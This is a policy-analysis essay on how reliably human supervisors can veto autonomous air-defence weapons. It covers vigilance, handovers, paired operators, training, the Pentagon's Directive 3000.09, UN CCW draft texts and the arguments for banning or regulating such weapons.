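Each change of watch replaces a supervisor who knows the situation with one who still has to learn it. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in 15 to 30 minutes early for this reason. Suppose a new weapons supervisor needs ten minutes to learn which tracks are friendly, which flights are due back and which mode the weapon is in. If supervisors change every half-hour, the one in charge is still learning the situation for a third of the time. If they change every two hours, the share falls to about 8%.

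The incoming supervisor could spend those ten minutes beside the outgoing one. This closes the gap but adds a third to working time for half-hour watches and 8% for two-hour watches. Changing only one crew member at a time also helps, because somebody in the control station then always knows what has been happening.

A written handover list can include facts that crews lacked or forgot in earlier shootdowns, such as the weapon's mode, faults in the identification equipment and friendly flights still in the air. It is worse at conveying a suspicion that a track has been behaving oddly. But the incoming operator hasn't spent an hour accepting the computer's label and may question it.

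How often supervisors should rotate depends on how busy the post is. On a quiet night, a new supervisor has little to catch up on, so frequent changes do little harm. At a busy post, the situation takes longer to learn, and a handover during an attack could be worse than leaving a tired supervisor in place.

### What a second operator could add

Suppose each of two operators misses 40% of the weapon's errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the second operator adds nothing and the pair misses 40%. In general,

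share missed by the pair = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where p is the share that each operator misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

| Each operator misses | Independent (ρ = 0) | Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | Identical (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 28% | 40% |
| 55% | 30% | 43% | 55% |

A shared display could easily produce the middle column. Suppose a quarter of the errors look exactly like real missiles on the screen, so no operator relying on it can catch them, and each operator independently misses a fifth of the rest. Each operator then misses 40% of all errors, and the pair misses 28%. Adding operators at the same screen could never bring the miss rate below 25%.

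The lower row allows for social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. In Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system found 25% fewer of its failures than people who worked alone. At that rate, an operator who would catch 60% of errors alone would catch 45% when sharing the task. If the two operators also tend to miss the same errors, the pair misses 43%, slightly more than the 40% that one operator working alone would miss.

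### What happened when two people checked the machine

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews on a simulated flight task. A computer aid told participants when to press certain buttons, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The instruments showed the correct information each time, and participants knew that the instruments were always accurate.

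In *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people had missed events independently at that rate, they would both have missed only about 0.6 of the six. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, which may have reduced the benefit of a partner, but weapons crews have other duties too.

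In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants supervise a simulated chemical plant, where they could verify each of the computer's 144 decisions by opening the raw data. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while people who believed a partner was doing the same job checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone.

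Two people who each checked 112 decisions independently would together have covered about 137. Two who each checked 85 would have covered about 119, so these pairs did slightly better than chance at checking different decisions. Their coverage fell short because each person checked less. Over the 48-minute session, people working alone began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less, so the gap between them widened. The experiment was small, so it doesn't rule out some benefit from a partner. It also measured checks rather than caught errors, because the automation never failed.

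Other experiments are more favourable to pairs. In one that See describes, people watched a simulated air traffic display for drones on a collision course. Pairs who worked side by side without conferring found 25% more targets than individuals did. In an older experiment, two people detected more signals than one, but adding a third made no significant difference. Three people working separately also did better than three working together.

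Automation may explain the difference. In the favourable experiments, people searched for the signals themselves, whereas Skitka's and Cymek's participants had other tasks competing for their attention while they checked a machine that was usually right. If automation is the cause, a second operator helps more with lapses of attention than with misplaced trust, and a weapons crew has to deal with both.

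### Making the second opinion count

Expecting individual feedback can reduce social loafing. In the 2018 experiments, paired people who expected feedback on their own performance each monitored the system about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) also found that such feedback reduced loafing when people expected it, in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. To provide this feedback, a force could log which tracks each operator examines and review the log with that operator afterwards.

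Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers did this with pilots in a flight simulator, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Keeping the two operators' judgments separate also helps. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent significantly less time searching, although the pairs still found more targets than individuals.

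This suggests that a second operator should judge a track before hearing a colleague's opinion, and ideally before seeing the computer's label. There is time to do this for an aircraft that has been on the screen for ten minutes, but not for a missile that will arrive in 20 seconds.

Rank also makes a second operator's check less independent. A junior operator who has seen an officer accept a track has a reason to keep quiet, and Cymek cites hospital interviews that describe the same deference when staff double-check drug doses. The Navy's investigators faulted the Gettysburg's crew for similarly failing to speak up. Hawley and colleagues suggest that air defence crews may need training like the aviation industry's crew resource management, which teaches crews to use everything each member knows.

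Commanders must also decide whether one operator's objection is enough to stop the weapon. In the independent case above, if either operator can veto, the pair catches 84% of errors but makes nearly twice as many wrong vetoes as one operator. If both must object, the pair catches only 36% of errors but makes far fewer wrong vetoes. The better rule depends on how much worse it is to hit a friendly aircraft than to let a missile through.

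### Inserted errors

A force could insert fake errors into a weapons crew's display, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images. This should make supervisors readier to object. The supervisor described earlier, who had a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and considered a missed error and a wrong veto equally bad, caught only 0.7% of wrong engagements when one in 1,000 was wrong. If trainers add 20 fake errors for every 1,000 real engagements, and the supervisor takes them as seriously as real ones, the ideal threshold for a veto falls and the supervisor catches about 18% of wrong engagements. The supervisor also wrongly vetoes between one and two of every 1,000 real engagements.

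The supervisor in this example has become more willing to report errors, but no better at recognising them. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error is much worse than a wrong veto.

Fake errors also let trainers tell operators how well they are doing. According to See, such feedback usually increases detections and can reduce the decline over a watch. But when feedback stops, performance declines more among people who received it constantly than among those who received it occasionally. Irregular tests throughout a deployment are therefore likely to work better than a burst of tests beforehand.

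As with simulators, trainers can insert only the errors they have thought of. Operators may also learn to recognise these planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

### Alerts from outside the system

An alert can direct a supervisor to one track among dozens, but only if the supervisor notices it. In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (2014), Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues tested five alert designs on 30 French air traffic specialists, who guided an aircraft while responding to alerts towards the edge of a large screen. The specialists missed 41 of the 480 alerts that used coloured or blinking text, like those on controllers' own screens. They missed none of the 720 that used more conspicuous movement. The two most intrusive designs, which darkened the rest of the screen or drew converging circles across it, made them worse at guiding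 their aircraft. A box of moving arrowheads around the aircraft the alert concerned caught their attention without making their guidance worse.

A warning that a computer has mistaken a jet for a missile has to come from evidence the computer didn't use, such as another type of radar, the position an airliner broadcasts or a list of flights due home. A separate monitor for the identification equipment could have warned the Gettysburg's crew that a missing friendly signal meant little.

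Suppose an independent alert detects 90% of wrong engagements and also goes off in 1% of correct ones. If one engagement in 1,000 is wrong, the alert will go off about 11 times in 1,000 engagements and be right about once. Checking 11 engagements is much easier than looking for one error among 1,000, and a crew may have time to do it properly. But after ten false alarms, the crew may be inclined to ignore the next alert.

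People also look less carefully when they expect an alert. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with a computer aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without one. The aid still raised the overall share of events handled correctly from 84% to 89%. With an independent alert on a weapon, the crew would probably catch more errors in total but be less likely to find the ones the alert missed.

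### Training on the machine's mistakes

General instructions to be careful achieve little. In Skitka's crew experiment, telling participants that they must verify the computer's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Explaining how people come to rely too much on such aids cut the number of wrong instructions that participants followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't help them notice events that the aid failed to announce.

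Hawley and colleagues argue for more specific training, in which soldiers learn when and why the weapon's labels are unreliable, so that they can distrust the labels in those situations and rely on them in others. They cite evidence that people can manage imperfect automation if they know what its faults are and what causes them. Such training requires the developer and the armed forces to find those faults and be candid about them.

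The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot simulations to include "unbriefed surprises". Hawley's team agreed but warned against merely adding the errors of 2003 to the script. Once crews have drilled a particular error often enough, handling it becomes routine, and the next war will produce different errors. Crews need to practise with many varied errors, with an expert on hand to explain each decision afterwards.

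In 2006 Hawley and colleagues estimated that an American officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire in about eight months, and an enlisted assistant in about nine. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, including time served in a unit, and an American air traffic controller handling aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40. The comparison suggests that other organisations consider similar work much harder to learn than the US Army did. It doesn't prove that longer training prevents wrong engagements, and Hawley's team doesn't claim to know how long training should be.

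### The people required

Two people working 12-hour shifts can fill one seat around the clock. A schedule of three hours on and nine off takes four people, and adding a second operator to each watch raises the total to eight, before allowing for leave, illness and training.

Few forces have that many people to spare. In September 2020, the Navy had 15% fewer enlisted crew than its ships required, compared with 8% fewer four years earlier. By 2023, the average ship had 14 more sailors than at the time of the 2017 collisions, according to Military Times' *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep* (2023), but the Navy still reported shortfalls.

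| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | People required |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter watches and breaks | Attention | Up to twice as many per seat, fewer if crew members swap jobs |
| Overlapping handovers | Situation awareness | 8% more working time for two-hour watches |
| Second operator at the same display | Attention | Twice as many |
| Second operator with other information | Attention and misplaced trust | Twice as many, or one person shared between posts |
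| Inserted errors | Attention and reluctance to object | A small team to design and run them |
| Independent alerts | Attention and misplaced trust | No more on watch |
| Training on machine errors | Misplaced trust | More instructors, and longer before each operator qualifies |

Breaks and handover lists take little effort, so they are worth adopting even though most of the evidence for breaks comes from laboratories. If a force can add one more person, it should probably place them somewhere other than the same display. For example, someone at the air base with the flight schedule and a direct line to several batteries could tell a crew that four jets were on their way home, which a second operator could not learn from the radar picture.

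## What do military policy and treaty talks require of the supervisor?

Armed forces can give their crews breaks, second operators and practice with the machine's mistakes, but neither the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons nor the draft text in the UN talks requires them to. Both address whether people can stop the weapon, but don't require anyone to measure how often a supervisor would stop it in time after ten quiet hours. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, comes a little closer to imposing such a duty, because a commander who relies on an exhausted supervisor may be neglecting an available precaution.

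### The American standard

The United States has one of the most detailed published policies. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

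The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, objects that the directive doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that no single level suits every weapon, and that people also exercise judgment when they choose a weapon and set its limits. That is reasonable, since a captain who lets a ship's gun fire only at objects moving at missile speed has made a judgment about force, even if nobody examines each one. But on this reading, a military can meet the standard before the supervisor's watch begins.

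The directive addresses the supervisor's job more directly when it defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Such a weapon is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed. This implies a time limit, since a stop control that works only after the damage is done wouldn't qualify. But the definition covers only the weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it even if no one has shown that crews use the control in time. The wording also seems meant for a runaway weapon that someone shuts down after it starts to go wrong. A supervisor who notices the error when the first jet is shot down, and stops the weapon before it hits the second, might count as having intervened before the damage became unacceptable.

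The rules on displays are more concrete. The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand, and it must show which actions the system will take and which are left to the operator. It must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that met these rules might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 by showing the tactical director which mode the batteries were in. It would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the crew that fired on it believed the system's label.

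The services must also certify that operators are trained in what the system can do, and must review that training periodically so that crews understand the system's limits under realistic conditions. Patriot crews in 2003 lacked this knowledge. The directive sets no maximum watch length, minimum crew size or sleep requirement.

### The review that supervised weapons can skip

The directive's senior review comes closest to testing the supervisor. Before a force fields a new autonomous weapon, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that its interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise appropriate judgment. "Demonstrated" means more than intended by design, so reviewers who took the word seriously could ask to see crews catch errors late in a shift.

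The Pentagon waives this review for supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles. It also waives it for those that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where the supervisor may be far from the weapon. Having a supervisor therefore helps exempt a weapon from the only review that would require senior officials to ask whether supervision works.

The case for the exemption is that these weapons are familiar, they fire at missiles and drones rather than people, and a force under attack may need them quickly. They still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and officials have to document why the exemption applies. But a Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode appears to qualify for the exemption, and Patriot's record in 2003 doesn't suggest that familiarity is enough.

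The review's practical effect is hard to judge. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through it, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the review to particular weapons.

Ordinary testing could fill the gap. The directive calls for realistic operational tests of every autonomous weapon, exempt or not, and lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester also sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. Officials would therefore have ample authority to measure missed vetoes, but nobody is required to do so. The directive also calls for officials to set minimum thresholds of risk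 and reliability for the performance of the autonomy, but not for that of the human supervisor.

A convincing test would also need to be fairly large. Suppose testers insert five wrong engagements and the crew stops all five. A crew that misses 45% of errors would do this about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the result rules out little. For testers to show with the same confidence that crews miss fewer than 10%, the crews would have to stop 29 in a row. If the question is how crews perform in the tenth hour of a watch, all 29 have to come in that hour.

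### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the 3 September deadline or since, so the 2023 text is the latest one that outsiders can judge.

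The memorandum, which mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, gives some indication of how the directive may change. It calls for the updated directive to respect the chain of command and "operational authorities", and it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It doesn't repeat the phrase about human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon may still keep that phrase, since the memorandum leaves the details of the directive to it, but the memorandum doesn't require it to.

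Gallego (2026), a US senator, raised this worry in a letter to the defense secretary a week later. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Both changes would affect the supervisor. Shorter testing would presumably cut the long trials first, since they take the most time and usually produce no event, but those are the trials that would reveal a decline in vigilance.

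Just Security argues for a narrower revision that tightens the definitions, because people routinely confuse operator-supervised weapons with other kinds. Clearer categories would help but would still classify weapons according to their design. Congress could write its own standard. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the defence bill includes a provision on human judgment, but the provision doesn't specify what that judgment involves.

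### Britain and China

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence says it wants "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that this may mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. As in the American policy, a commander's choices before the watch begins can count as human involvement.

China's position depends more directly on whether a human can stop the weapon. In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, China listed five features of the weapons it considers unacceptable. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started operating. Other governments and analysts generally take the list to mean that a weapon must have all five features to be banned. On that reading, a working stop control would be enough to exempt a weapon from the ban, even if people rarely used it in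 time.

After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. "Involved" is also weaker than "control" or "judgment", because even a sleepy supervisor on the loop is involved in some sense.

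### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Policies and political understandings can change with a government, but the law of armed conflict is harder to change. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one" or if the expected harm to civilians becomes excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

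Read literally, the duty to cancel an attack when it has "become apparent" that the target is civilian begins only when somebody recognises the error, which is the third of the five steps of a veto. On that reading, if a weapon has labelled an airliner as a missile and is about to fire, a supervisor in the fourteenth hour of a shift who is looking at the screen but not taking it in hasn't broken the duty. It would be strange for the rule to reward inattention, and a lawyer could argue that something is apparent when a reasonable operator would have seen it, but the text doesn't settle the point.

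Other parts of Article 57 apply earlier and to other people. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and forces must take constant care to spare civilians. States generally understand "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A commander at a peacetime base with spare crews could relieve a supervisor after two hours, but the commander of an isolated battery with one trained crew, under attack for the third night, may have nobody to send. The same 14-hour shift might therefore breach the duty at the base but not at the battery.

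This makes IHL more demanding than the directive in one respect, because its requirements depend on what people could actually have done. That is hard to prove. After a mistaken shootdown, a court or inquiry would have to establish that a rested supervisor would probably have caught the error, which is often doubtful when the supervisor had 20 seconds.

The rule also probably doesn't cover friendly fire, which accounts for many of the accidents that air defence crews worry about most. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", and its precautions exist to protect civilians, such as the passengers on Iran Air 655. The shootdowns of the Tornado and the two F/A-18s would therefore fall under military discipline and safety rules more than the law of war.

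### The UN draft

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), is provisional, and no part of it counts as agreed until the whole text is agreed.

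The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. That should include a weapon with a human on the loop, because it can do all three alone even if someone can stop it. But the draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later, and countries that own ship defence guns and missile batteries have an obvious reason to ask for those to be excluded.

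The central sentence of the December draft is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. The pairing is a compromise, since the United States has long preferred "judgment" and many other states "control". In September 2026 delegates discussed the wording "control and human judgment". The order matters because "human" naturally applies to both nouns in the December draft but only to "judgment" in the September wording, which a state could argue allows software to exercise the control.

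The draft then lists measures that states "should" take. Most of them limit the weapon's task, by restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and by confining use to military objects. These limits would reduce how much depends on the supervisor. A human should also assess the legal obligations, which a commander or lawyer could do before the weapon is switched on.

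Only one of these measures concerns stopping the weapon once it is running. States should ensure that it "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a loitering munition with a timer would comply even if nobody were watching it. A timer is little use on a missile battery, so compliance there depends on what "timely" means. A gun whose crew has five seconds to intervene would struggle to comply if the word means soon enough to prevent a wrong engagement, but nearly any weapon with a switch would comply if it means soon enough to prevent further ones.

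The draft addresses misplaced trust more explicitly than the American directive does. It says states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", a term the directive doesn't use. The draft also calls for realistic simulations, training and understandable interfaces. It doesn't mention fatigue, boredom or time on watch. A delegation could argue that "context-appropriate" control covers them, since a 12-hour night shift is part of the context, but nothing in the draft suggests that this reading was intended.

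### What states decided in November 2026

The main question at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was whether any of this would become law. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that states negotiate a treaty and complete a "draft protocol" by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted one in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

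The United States proposed something much looser, five more years of work towards a nonbinding instrument, in a paper of 4 November described in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It argued that existing law already applies, that states can update nonbinding rules faster, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The argument about faster updates is fair for rules about displays or software, but less persuasive for rules about human fatigue, which has changed very little since Mackworth's clock test.

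Russia also opposed binding rules and delayed the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who says the conference never formally adopted its agenda and met informally all week. By Rauf's account, states agreed after a night of talks to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They avoided the word "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

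Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the convention's 128 member states couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), they left the expert group to recommend what legal force the instrument should have. The group is due to meet in March and August 2027. Because it works by consensus, one state can block any sentence about the supervisor.

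Several European governments would accept binding rules. In 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. A weapon with an inattentive supervisor would be regulated, not outlawed, because someone is in command of it and can in principle turn it off.

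The Red Cross asks for more than the other texts, which mostly describe what the equipment permits. During the conference, it warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, in a statement published as ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Its 2021 position is more specific about the supervisor and calls for rules that ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". The word "effective" concerns what the supervision achieves.

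### An exhausted supervisor with a stop button

The supervisor in the fourteenth hour has a clear display, a working stop control and an up-to-date training certificate, and the weapon defends a base against missiles. On an ordinary reading, most of these texts would accept this arrangement.

| Text | Legal force | What it asks for | Would this supervisor satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the US armed forces as policy | A design that allows appropriate judgment, trained operators, realistic tests | Probably |
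| British policy (2022) | Policy | Context-appropriate human involvement | Probably |
| China's criteria (2022) | Proposal | That someone can terminate the weapon's operation | Yes |
| Additional Protocol I | Binds its parties | Feasible precautions, and stopping once an error is apparent | The supervisor perhaps, the commander perhaps not |
| UN draft (December 2025) | Not agreed | Context-appropriate judgement and control, timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism | Probably |
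| Red Cross position (2021) | Proposal | Effective supervision and timely intervention | No, unless crews have shown they can still do the job |

The "probably" answers could change without any new wording. If the Pentagon's testers decided that a realistic test of a missile battery includes the end of a 24-hour shift, the directive would become hard to meet. An expert group could likewise define "context-appropriate" to account for hours on watch. For now, a force can choose the easier reading, and since it seldom publishes its tests, outsiders can't tell which one it chose.

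Drafters of such rules have reasons to avoid numerical requirements. A fixed limit on watches could leave a short-handed battery unmanned, and a required catch rate would be hard to verify and might reveal weaknesses to an enemy. But civil aviation regulators face some of the same problems and still limit controllers' hours. A military rule could allow commanders to exceed the limit in an emergency if they recorded doing so, much as the directive lets the deputy secretary waive its senior review.

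## Do vigilance limits justify a ban, regulation or neither?

Vigilance limits are a good reason to regulate weapons whose operators can only veto attacks, on the assumption that the veto will often fail, but they don't on their own justify banning every such weapon. Campaigners for a ban cite evidence that people supervise machines badly to argue that people need more control over each attack. Defenders of autonomous weapons use much the same evidence to argue that live supervision was never much of a safeguard. Others would limit what the weapons may do, or focus on design and planning.

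### A veto is not control

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, makes the most direct case against relying on a veto. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he reduces the engineers' scale of automation to five levels and judges each one.

| Level | Who does what | Loop term | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
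| 1 | A human deliberates about the target before any attack | In | Ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses | In | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve | In | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | On | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks with no human involved | Off | Unacceptable |

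The argument for a ban runs as follows:

1. The laws of war require whoever attacks to deliberate about whether the target is legitimate and what harm the attack may do.
2. Deliberation takes time and attention. Without them, people fall back on automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and accepts whatever the computer suggests.
3. A supervisor with a short time to veto, perhaps after hours of quiet, lacks both.
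4. A veto is therefore not meaningful human control.
5. States should prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control.

In *Meaningful Human Control*, Roff and Moyes (2016) hold that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without being aware of the situation, isn't in control. The same seems true of a person who fails to press a stop button because they aren't aware of the situation.

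Sharkey also objects that, with a veto, the attack goes ahead if the supervisor is still unsure whether a person is a civilian when time runs out. Soldiers in doubt must presume that the person is a civilian. This objection would hold even if the supervisor were perfectly alert.

The weakest step is the claim that supervisors lack the time to deliberate, which is true of only some of them. Sharkey blames the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 on the demands of a fast veto, but the crew that hit the Tornado probably had about a minute and seems to have launched the missile itself. Sharkey's reasoning would also rule out more than the veto. If level 3 is unacceptable too, then so is Patriot's semi-automatic mode as well as its automatic one, and a base with a missile 20 seconds away would have almost no acceptable defence.

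In a January 2026 statement to the UN talks, Human Rights Watch called for something narrower, an explicit ban on systems that "inherently lack meaningful human control". A gun that always fires too soon for even the fastest possible veto fits that description, at least if the veto is its crew's only form of control. A missile battery whose crew could stop a wrong engagement after two hours on watch, but not after fourteen, doesn't fit, because the fault lies in how the force runs it. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) likewise proposes regulating the systems that its prohibitions don't cover. On the campaigners' own wording, then, tired supervisors are mainly a reason for regulation.

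A supporter of the ban could answer that "inherent" should include whatever predictably happens to crews in war. If every army that buys a weapon ends up running 14-hour watches, the weakness is effectively built in, and no outside inspector can tell which crews have slept. This is a good reply where the veto is the only thing protecting civilians, but a weaker one where the weapon has other safeguards.

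### Limit the target, the place and the time

The Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) would allow some autonomous weapons and restrict their use. Their argument, roughly, is this:

1. Some autonomous weapons do a necessary job that people are too slow to do, such as stopping missiles.
2. The danger depends on what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and who is nearby.
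3. Supervisors are unreliable, so supervision can't be the only safeguard.
4. States should limit targets, area and duration, require supervision as well, and ban the weapons that such limits can't make safe.

Boulanin and colleagues call people "by default bad supervisors" of autonomous systems, yet they think the law requires supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. These claims are compatible if supervision is one of several layers of protection. Suppose limits on what a weapon may target and where it may operate cut its wrong engagements from 20 in every 10,000 to 2. Rarer errors are harder to catch, so suppose the share that the supervisor vetoes also falls, from 60% to 30%. The number of wrong engagements that go through still drops from 8 in every 10,000 to 1.4.

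Such limits can fail in practice. Boulanin and colleagues recall that armed forces fenced and marked minefields to keep civilians out, but this didn't work, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. However, a mine can lie in the ground for years with nobody able to switch it off, which a limit on duration is meant to prevent.

Limiting how long a missile defence system operates is awkward, because the threat can last for months. A force could instead limit how long a battery stays in automatic mode. This fits Hawley's view that Patriot needs near-autonomous operation mainly against mass missile attacks. A crew that used automatic mode only when it expected such an attack would spend less time in the mode where inattention is dangerous. But a surprise attack might come while the battery was in its slower mode.

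Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) would turn vigilance limits into if-then rules, in which a weapon's mission, location and way of working determine the level of human control the law requires. Their paper, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, makes a high level of control the default and allows exceptions only by international agreement, which would stop a government from exempting its own weapon. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so an exception for missile defence could be as hard to obtain there as a treaty.

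In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) objects to "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch" and would replace "meaningful" control with "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted. One suggested aid is cognitive forcing, an interface that makes users think before they decide. For example, it might require them to confirm from another source that no civilians are near a target before they can approve an attack.

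A required check would help people who approve attacks. A supervisor on the loop doesn't approve attacks, so the weapon must either wait for the check, which puts the human in the loop, or fire while the human is still checking. A rule also probably can't keep anyone's mind from wandering. When Mackworth told observers to be on high alert, they did no better.

An advantage of limits on the weapon itself is that investigators can check compliance without judging anyone's state of mind. They can use a log to prove that a weapon left its permitted area or stayed in automatic mode for 30 hours, but not to prove that the supervisor was paying attention.

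### Control comes before the watch

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, begins an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an imagined strike. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will reach a residential area in 15 seconds and prompts its operator to approve an attack. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone fires without an answer and kills six non-combatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because designers and campaign planners had already made decisions that led to the strike.

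The argument for looking earlier is:

1. People make decisions about a weapon from its first design to its last attack.
2. The early decisions settle most of what the weapon can do, and people have time to think about them.
3. The operator acts last, with the least time and possibly after hours of boredom.
4. States should therefore concentrate on design, testing, planning and command, and the operator's lapses matter less.

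Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* comes close to this position. It suggests that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved, and warns that vigilance fatigue and poor displays can make their interventions "more symbolic than substantive". It still gives them the job of ending attacks that go wrong. Trabucco is more cautious about the conclusion and doesn't claim that any one stage matters most.

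The imagined strike supports the argument well because somebody chose to let the drone fire if the operator didn't respond. If the drone had been required to wait for an answer, the six people would have survived however long the operator took to decide.

Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot who tested supervisors of Tomahawk missiles, wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes to have a senior person certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and to have the weapon certified through rigorous tests showing that it identifies and attacks such targets better than people would. She thinks Tomahawks already meet this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but in 2019 she thought weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets were nowhere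 near meeting it.

One of Cummings's own examples shows that time to plan doesn't help if everyone has the wrong location for the target. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. People had chosen the coordinates in advance, without the pressure of combat, but they had used faulty maps, and the review failed to catch the mistake. Cummings answers that the line of accountability for such a mistake is at least clear.

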